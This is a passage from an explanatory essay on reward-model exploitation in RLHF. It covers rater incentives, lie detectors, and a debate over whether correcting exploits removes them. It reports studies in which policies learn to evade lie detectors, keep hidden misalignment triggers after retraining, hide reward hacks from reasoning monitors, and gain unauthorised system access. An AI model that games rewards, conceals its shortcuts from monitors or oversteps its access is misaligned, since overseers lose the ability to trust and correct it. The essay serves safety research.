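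### Letting raters answer "I don't know"

When raters don't know which response is better but have to choose one, their guess is recorded as a label. Errors from random guesses tend to cancel out, but if raters guess from appearance, the reward model learns to reward appearance. An "I don't know" option lets raters avoid guessing, but developers still have to decide what to do with those answers.

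If a rater says they can't tell which response is better and developers drop the pair, the exploit keeps its high score and the policy keeps producing it. If developers treat the answer as a tie, retraining the reward model pulls the two scores together, which removes the exploit's lead but doesn't push it below the better response. Developers can also send the pair to someone better informed for review.

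The raters in Wen and colleagues' study could answer "unsure", but the pay scheme discouraged it. A fully confident judgement of a program earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. "Unsure" earned $2, while a rater with no idea would earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence. Wen and colleagues designed the scheme this way on purpose and warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities. If developers instead paid $3 for a correct answer, $2 for "I don't know" and nothing for a mistake, raters would do best to answer only when they were more than two thirds sure.

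Even with better incentives, an "I don't know" option works only if raters notice that they can't judge an answer. After RLHF, raters on the passage questions approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, and in those cases they would have had no reason to choose "I don't know". Raters may also be unsure about good answers. The policy that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness alone often explained its answers to the passage questions unconvincingly, which led raters to choose "unsure". Treating "unsure" as disapproval would have penalised some correct answers.

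### Choosing raters by expertise

In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the rater as well as the comparison. The methods give rater j a reliability β_j and assume that

P(rater j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_j · (r(A) − r(B)))).

If A is better by one point, a rater with β_j = 0 chooses it 50% of the time, a rater with β_j = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and a rater with β_j = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. Developers can then send each comparison to the rater whose answer should be most informative.

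With a positive β_j, the rater is more likely to pick the better response on every pair, so this formula allows only for random error. A negative β_j would describe someone who favours the worse response on every pair. Neither describes a person who judges most answers well but falls for invented statistics. Some newer methods come closer by letting reliability vary with the type of prompt, but two answers to the same prompt can differ greatly in how misleading they are.

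Screening raters does not remove the problem. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and kept 35 after a trial, dropping those who made too many mistakes or blindly agreed with the model. They also hired 20 programmers and kept ten. The results in the table come from the people who passed. They did not compare more and less capable raters, so their study doesn't show how much further expertise would help. In the GPT-4o case, some experts noticed something that ordinary users did not, but none of the experts had flagged sycophancy by name.

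### Critiques and evidence

A language model can also point out possible faults to the rater, but the rater may adopt its opinion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could remove the benefit of asking a person.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI assistant helps people check facts in AI-written text. The assistant improved their accuracy, but people relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Combining separate human and AI ratings, based on the AI's confidence, also worked better than using either alone.

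*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a further finding that people who see a model's answers rely on them too much when the model has low confidence. Those are the cases where independent human judgement would add most. For exploit search, this suggests that an assistant should show the rater the relevant part of the passage or a failing test, and leave the verdict to the rater.

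Fact-checking is a favourable case because evidence is often available and easy to read. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on critiques and similar aids has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They name one study of critiques, by William Saunders and colleagues, as an exception.

Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. In four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these trials, and many praised the rejected response. Developers therefore can't assume that a plausible explanation reveals why a rater chose a response, although the original choice may still have been right. Wu suggests having raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose.

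### Lie detectors

Another approach is to look for signs of deception inside the policy. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a labelling method called SOLiD. Developers first train a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, using a small set of responses reliably labelled as truthful or deceptive. During labelling, this lie detector flags suspicious responses, which go to an expensive, trusted rater, while cheaper raters judge the rest.

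Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of rater. The simulated labels gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for lying is 2 − 3t, so indiscriminate lying earns more reward than honesty only if t is below one third. Yet policies trained with reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their responses even when the detector had caught well over half of the lies in the dataset, because they had learned which lies it missed. Policies became honest if the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough.

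*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, June 2026) reports a larger test of SOLiD, on models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of the final policy's responses for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. When the detector rarely flagged honest answers, rejecting flagged responses worked about as well as having experts review them.

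That condition failed when the detector was trained on a different dataset. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on matching data flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other data flagged 4% to 14% for Llama and more than 40% for Qwen. Each false alarm sends an honest answer to an expensive expert, so a high false alarm rate wipes out the savings that motivate the method.

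Hollinsworth and colleagues also used simulated raters, so neither study measured whether a detector helps people. Every lie in their main dataset contradicted information in the prompt, and they note that a monitor reading the text could easily spot such lies. Detectors look less promising in harder cases. *Did you lie* reports that activation-based detectors perform much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on the wrong programs from their own policy and found it not much better than guessing, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A policy that has learned to write convincing programs may have no detectable internal sign of lying.

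### Many misleading cases or few careful reviews

Searching for exploits can increase the share of misleading pairs that raters see. Suppose each rater is right on 80% of ordinary pairs and 30% of misleading ones. A majority vote of five raters is then right on 94% of ordinary pairs and 16% of misleading ones. If 10% of passively collected pairs are misleading, the vote is right on 86% of all pairs. If a search raises the misleading share to 60%, a vote of the same five raters is right on only 47%, which is worse than chance.

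Current searches may not find exploits that fool the rater. Human judges recognised most of the exploits that Adv-RM found. A search guided by disagreement between two reward models would also tend to miss persuasive exploits if both models had learned from the same raters, because both would have learned what persuades those raters. A search for the highest score does not have this problem, and it should increasingly return persuasive exploits after several rounds have removed the obvious ones.

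Exploit search has the advantage of producing few cases. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 exploits would take 500 hours, while doing the same for 100,000 passive comparisons would take 50,000. Developers could use experts, full test suites and source documents to check the smaller set.

This is enough only if careful review makes each rater right more than half of the time. If review raises individual accuracy on misleading pairs from 30% to 70%, the accuracy of a five-rater majority vote rises from 16% to 84%. If it raises individual accuracy only to 45%, the majority's accuracy reaches 41%, and adding more raters lowers it further.

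Developers can estimate how often exploits fool the raters by sending a random sample of labelled exploits to reviewers with more time and information. A sample of 100 gives the rate of disagreement with a standard error of at most five percentage points. If the reviewers overturn more than half of the labels, retraining on those labels is likely to do more harm than good. The reviewers may share some of the raters' mistakes, and the estimate will miss those.

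## Is exploitation a danger in itself, or only a cost in labels?

Even if raters recognise every exploit they see, the policy has already received reward for those exploits by the time the labels take effect. In 2023, AI safety researchers Adam Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt debated in online comments how much this matters. Greenblatt thought the main consequence was a need for more labels. Gleave thought that the labels could become unaffordable, and that rewarding an exploit might change the policy in ways that later training would hide instead of removing.

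### What they disagreed about

The debate started from Gleave's essay for FAR AI, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It argues that the main AI system will exploit any vulnerable "helper", meaning an AI system used to train or check it, such as a reward model. The essay gives training methods subjective ratings for how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so. RLHF is rated medium for ability and high for incentive, because exploiting the reward model is one way to achieve the training objective. Imitation learning, in which a model copies human demonstrations, is also rated medium for ability but low for incentive. Gleave accepts that people can correct the reward model during training, but sees a significant risk that the main system will exploit it faster than they can respond.

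Greenblatt replied that online RLHF already tolerates a weak reward model, because fresh labels correct each exploit the policy finds, even if it then finds another. Greenblatt did not claim that this process ends in a reward model that nobody can exploit. The reward model only has to be right, on average, about what the current policy produces, and each batch of labels allows a little more optimisation. Developers release the policy, not the reward model, so the reward model's errors on outputs the policy never produces do no harm.

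On this view, a reward model that is easy to exploit is one that needs many labels to learn what people want. Greenblatt expected the number of labels needed to fall as models grow. He also expected companies to deal with exploits early for commercial reasons, since even a simple policy can find them and they make the product worse. He saw no further danger as long as the policy can't fool the raters.

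Gleave granted much of this. He thought that, at worst, ordinary RLHF would fail to converge and the policy would go from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. With enough human data and some tuning, he thought RLHF would probably work. His remaining objections were about how many labels would be enough, how quickly developers could collect them, and what the policy learns in the meantime.

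The two views predict different things.

| What to observe | Greenblatt | Gleave |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed for a given improvement | Fewer as models grow | Possibly far more on tasks that the starting model can't already do |
| Exploits in commercial systems | Companies fix them early | They persist where good labels are scarce, and companies fall back on less reliable rewards |
| A policy that learned an exploit and then received corrections | Behaves much like one that never learned it | May keep a tendency that training has only taught it to hide |

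### How fast could label costs grow?

Gleave worried that the number of labels needed might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task, whereas it would grow only linearly if the reward model generalised well. Suppose an answer can have any combination of k superficial features, such as padding, flattery or technical jargon, and the reward model scores all of them too highly. If one label on a padded answer corrects the score for padding everywhere, k labels are enough. If each label corrects only the exact combination that the rater saw, 2ᵏ labels are needed. For 10 features, the totals are 10 labels in the first case and 1,024 in the second. For 20 features, they are 20 and about a million, and a million labels would take one person about 17,500 hours at a minute each.

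Gleave said that in the exponential case developers might as well drop the reward model and have people reward the policy directly. A reward model saves labour only if a label on one answer also makes its scores for other answers more accurate.

Earlier results lie between these extremes. In the Go experiment, KataGo's defences didn't carry over smoothly from one version of the attack to the next, so the number of versions mattered. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a reward model trained on scores alone needed new repairs every round, while one trained on written critiques stayed reliable for much longer. How fast the number of labels needed grows may therefore depend on how much of the reason for a judgement each label includes.

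In Aouad and colleagues' measurements, the gain from M passively collected comparisons grows as √(log M), so the number needed rises very steeply. Doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion, because log M has to quadruple. Greenblatt's argument is about fresh labels on the current policy, and the law doesn't apply to those. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving suggests that fresh labels are much more efficient, but it was measured at only one level of performance, so it can't show whether the number of labels needed grows linearly or exponentially as tasks get harder.

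Greenblatt pointed to the commercial success of RLHF as evidence that label costs were manageable. Gleave thought that success might reflect the tasks developers had tried. He said RLHF worked well because the starting model could already do the task and training only had to bring the ability out. Teaching a model to do something much better than the people whose writing it learned from would, he thought, take far more reinforcement learning, and he doubted that anyone could collect enough human labels for it. A commenter objected that predicting human writing very well may require more ability than the writers had, so bringing out abilities the model already has could be enough even for superhuman performance.

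Both men thought the KL penalty helps explain why RLHF works despite weak reward models. The penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, and Gleave noted that this doesn't help if the starting model is misaligned. Correcting such a model might take a large amount of reinforcement learning with an accurate reward, perhaps a tenth as many steps as the original training. Developers with an exploitable reward model would either never attempt this or use a KL penalty that preserves the misalignment.

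How often the reward model is updated matters, as well as how many labels it gets. With bare scores, Ye and Benton's policy overoptimised again within 200 steps of each update. If new labels arrived every 800 steps, a policy that found an exploit after 200 would be rewarded for it during three quarters of its training. Collecting eight times as many labels at the same interval might not shorten that period. Developers would have to update more often, as Asghari and colleagues did after every 64 labels, or pause the policy's training while raters catch up. Both experiments used simulated raters, which answer at once, so neither shows how well people could keep pace.

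Commercial incentives have worked in some cases. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which fits Greenblatt's prediction. But Fein and colleagues still found well-known biases in high-quality reward models after years of attempts to fix them. Companies have a strong reason to stop a coding model from faking its test results, because customers notice. They have less reason to remove a fault that customers like, such as the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

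### The robustness tax

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from FAR AI, uses "robustness tax" to mean the performance a system gives up to resist attack. Its main example comes from image recognition. It reports that DensePure, the leading method in 2022 for provable resistance to small changes in an image, classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, a level that systems without such protection had reached four years earlier.

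During the debate, Gleave suggested a similar quantity for RLHF. He proposed to measure how serious the problem is by how many more labels his roll-back procedure, which restores a checkpoint after each correction, would need than ordinary RLHF. For a target quality q, the tax can be written as

tax(q) = (labels needed with roll-back) / (labels needed without it) − 1.

An experimenter would start ordinary online RLHF and roll-back from the same policy, use the same simulated rater and reward-model architecture for both, and count the labels each needs to reach a true score of q. If ordinary online RLHF needs 10,000 labels and roll-back needs 30,000, roll-back requires 200% more labels.

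Most of the extra labels would come from checking. In the worked example with answers A, B and C, both procedures need one label on B and one on C before the policy settles on A. But roll-back also requires raters to approve the outcome at each checkpoint. With 50 checkpoints and 100 labels for each approval, that adds 5,000 labels even if the policy never finds an exploit. Checking less often would save labels but mean discarding more training whenever raters found a fault.

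Settling the debate would require measuring how the tax changes as tasks get harder. If it stayed near 200%, developers could plan for it, and Greenblatt's description of the problem as a moderate loss of efficiency would hold. If it rose from 200% to 2,000% and then 20,000%, preventing exploits would soon become impractical, as Gleave feared. The tax could also be negative. If a policy overoptimises and can't recover, as happened in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RLHF might need more labels than roll-back, or never reach q.

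The experiments described earlier gave each method a fixed number of labels or rounds, so none of them measured this quantity. A comparable figure exists for compute. Adv-RM took three times as many GPU-hours as conventional RLHF, or 200% more, but it trained a separate searcher and used no human labels.

Counting labels also leaves out any lasting effect on the policy. Two procedures might reach the same q even if one policy had learned and unlearned twenty exploits and the other had learned none. The tax measures the extra labels needed to get the second policy, but not whether that policy is better.

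### Does correction remove what the policy learned?

Gleave pictured training as a path through the space of possible programs. If the policy starts out harmless and receives reward only for good behaviour, it may become more capable while staying harmless. But if training ever rewards bad behaviour, it strengthens a part of the policy that works against the developers. Once the developers notice the behaviour and penalise it, training might remove that part or make it better at avoiding detection.

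Greenblatt did not see why occasional reward for exploits would greatly affect how a policy generalises. The exploits keep changing, and each one earns reward only for a while. Gleave at first called lasting harm to the policy his central concern. He later said that it was not central to his view and that he could imagine such harm either occurring or not.

Research has since given some evidence on this question by studying emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. It went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

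In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether later training removes this effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. In half the tests, they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original coding data but asked for nothing harmful.

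After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness had not fallen noticeably. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. A developer who tested the model only with the plain questions would have concluded that the problem was gone.

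This supports Gleave's worry in a weak form. The 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers from three training runs, and those ten came from two of the eight questions. Later training had also removed most of the effect. With the same coding instruction, models trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. But Dubiński and colleagues found similar results with a different set of benign examples and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

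Mixing good and bad examples in a single training run hid far more misalignment than it removed. Even GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the plain questions. When the questions included the coding instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, every fish recipe in the training data contained a poisonous ingredient, while the other recipes, 80% of the total, were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

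Online RLHF can give a policy a similar mixture, rewarding an exploit on some prompts and good behaviour on the rest. If the effect carries over, the policy could look safe in general tests but misbehave on prompts like those where the exploit was rewarded. To catch this, evaluators would have to include such prompts, so they would need to know what the exploits were. Labelled exploits from a search would give them a list.

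The effect may not carry over in full. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given text, whereas RLHF rewards what the model itself writes. They also deliberately chose harmful examples. Many reward-model exploits are only silly, such as stories that always contain the word "galactic", and learning to produce them may teach a policy nothing about deceiving or harming people. Finally, the good examples were ordinary conversation, so the later training did not correct the insecure code itself. An exploit label penalises the bad behaviour in the context where it occurred, so it might remove more of it.

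In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning, which comes closer to the case in dispute. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the study found emergent misalignment, and the model still misbehaved in some contexts after RLHF. This is evidence that reward hacking can generalise harmfully, and it shows that training on human feedback can leave some of the damage in place. However, the rewards came from automatic checks, and cheating on such a check may teach a policy something different from writing in a style that a reward model overrates.

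The Anthropic study also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add a training instruction that permits the bad behaviour, for instance by saying that reward hacking is allowed on this task. The model can then hack without learning that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and Anthropic has used it in production.

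Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also leave a hidden trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions while instructing it to do so. When the model later received the same instruction, it gave misaligned answers to the unrelated test questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. Training on its own answers is more like reinforcement learning, and in that version the model gave no misaligned answers when the instruction was only similar or opposite in meaning. In another version of the experiment, including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem, but neither change eliminated it.

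Whether leftover tendencies matter depends partly on what the policy can do. Greenblatt expected exploitation to make systems somewhat less useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributes them partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Such incidents can't show which part of training produced the fault. But a habit of pursuing reward at the expense of everything else is more dangerous in a system that can break into computers than in one that writes summaries.

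### Penalties on written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, developers can look for exploits in that reasoning too, but they also have another way to get a correction wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model.

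During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, hacks that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

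The result resembles the outcome Gleave feared, in which a model learns concealment from a correction. But penalising reasoning creates a different incentive from labelling behaviour. Suppose an honest solution earns 1 point, a shortcut earns 2, and developers subtract 1.5 points when the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Behaviour | Original reward | With a penalty on reasoning | After a label lowers the shortcut's score |
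|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | **2** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | **2** | **2** | 0.5 |

When the penalty applies to the model's reasoning, the policy's best option is to take the shortcut without mentioning it, because the shortcut still gets the same reward. A label on the solution lowers that reward whether or not the model mentions the shortcut, so the policy has to change its behaviour.

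This advantage depends on raters seeing the fault in the solution. If they can detect only the clumsier shortcuts, their labels lower the score of those shortcuts but leave subtle ones at 2 points, so the policy is again rewarded for hiding the fault. Labels on behaviour can therefore also teach concealment when raters are misled.

Developers can still use the reasoning to find exploits and choose which solutions go to raters, while keeping it out of both the reward and the raters' view. Some pressure on the reasoning may remain, because if raters mostly mark down shortcuts revealed in it, shortcuts that don't appear in it will keep higher scores on average. Adding some solutions chosen at random, or for a high score alone, would reduce this bias.

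### Keep, restore or discard the search policy?

A policy that has found exploits of the reward model to show raters has also learned to produce them. Developers can keep training it on the repaired reward model, restore an earlier checkpoint, or discard it and train another policy.

Keeping the policy that learned to exploit the reward model takes the least compute, and if Greenblatt is right, it doesn't reduce safety. In the experiments with repeated rounds, continuing to train such a policy produced poor quality after heavy overoptimisation but worked when updates came early. Even a policy that recovers its quality may retain a tendency that shows only on certain prompts, and neither experiment tested for this.

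Restoring a checkpoint removes everything the policy learned after that point, including anything that further training might have hidden. This works only if the checkpoint predates the exploit. A policy may start to favour a fault long before it is frequent enough for raters to notice, so developers might have to go back further than the last checkpoint and discard more useful learning.

Repeating a stretch of training until raters approve also has a selection effect. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a good policy, a 60% chance of one with an obvious fault and a 10% chance of one with a fault that raters miss. The raters reject the obvious faults, so they approve 40% of attempts, and a quarter of the approved policies have a hidden fault. If the new labels make obvious faults rarer but change nothing else, developers need fewer attempts, but a quarter of the approved policies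 still have a hidden fault. Roll-back therefore protects the policy only from exploits that raters reject.

Discarding the search policy is the most complete way to separate finding exploits from training the policy that developers keep. A searcher like the one in Adv-RM can train without a KL penalty, far past the point where its quality collapses, because nobody will use it afterwards. The policy that developers keep starts from a clean model and trains only on the repaired reward model. This way, no single policy has to exploit the reward model as hard as possible during the search and then stop exploiting it entirely.

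The new policy can still find exploits the searcher missed, and the reward model will reward it for them until raters notice. Discarding the searcher therefore reduces the number of exploits the new policy learns, perhaps by a lot, but does not guarantee that it learns none. Developers could combine the methods by running a separate search first and restoring a checkpoint if the main run later goes wrong.

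Whether to keep training the search policy or start afresh can depend on how serious the exploit is. If the policy has started to open every reply with "Okay", further training on the repaired reward model carries little risk. If it has learned to invent evidence or tamper with tests, undetected traces of that behaviour could do real harm, which justifies the compute for a fresh start. When developers can't tell how serious an exploit is, discarding the search policy is the safer default, since it doesn't require settling the debate between Gleave and Greenblatt.

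Experiments so far have compared these options only on quality. To test Gleave's concern, researchers could train a continued policy, a restored one and a new one on the same labels until they reach the same true score, then check for misbehaviour on unrelated questions, with and without cues from the prompts where the exploit had earned high reward. If the differences are as small as the one Dubiński and colleagues found after 10,000 good examples, researchers would need several thousand answers from each policy to detect them reliably.
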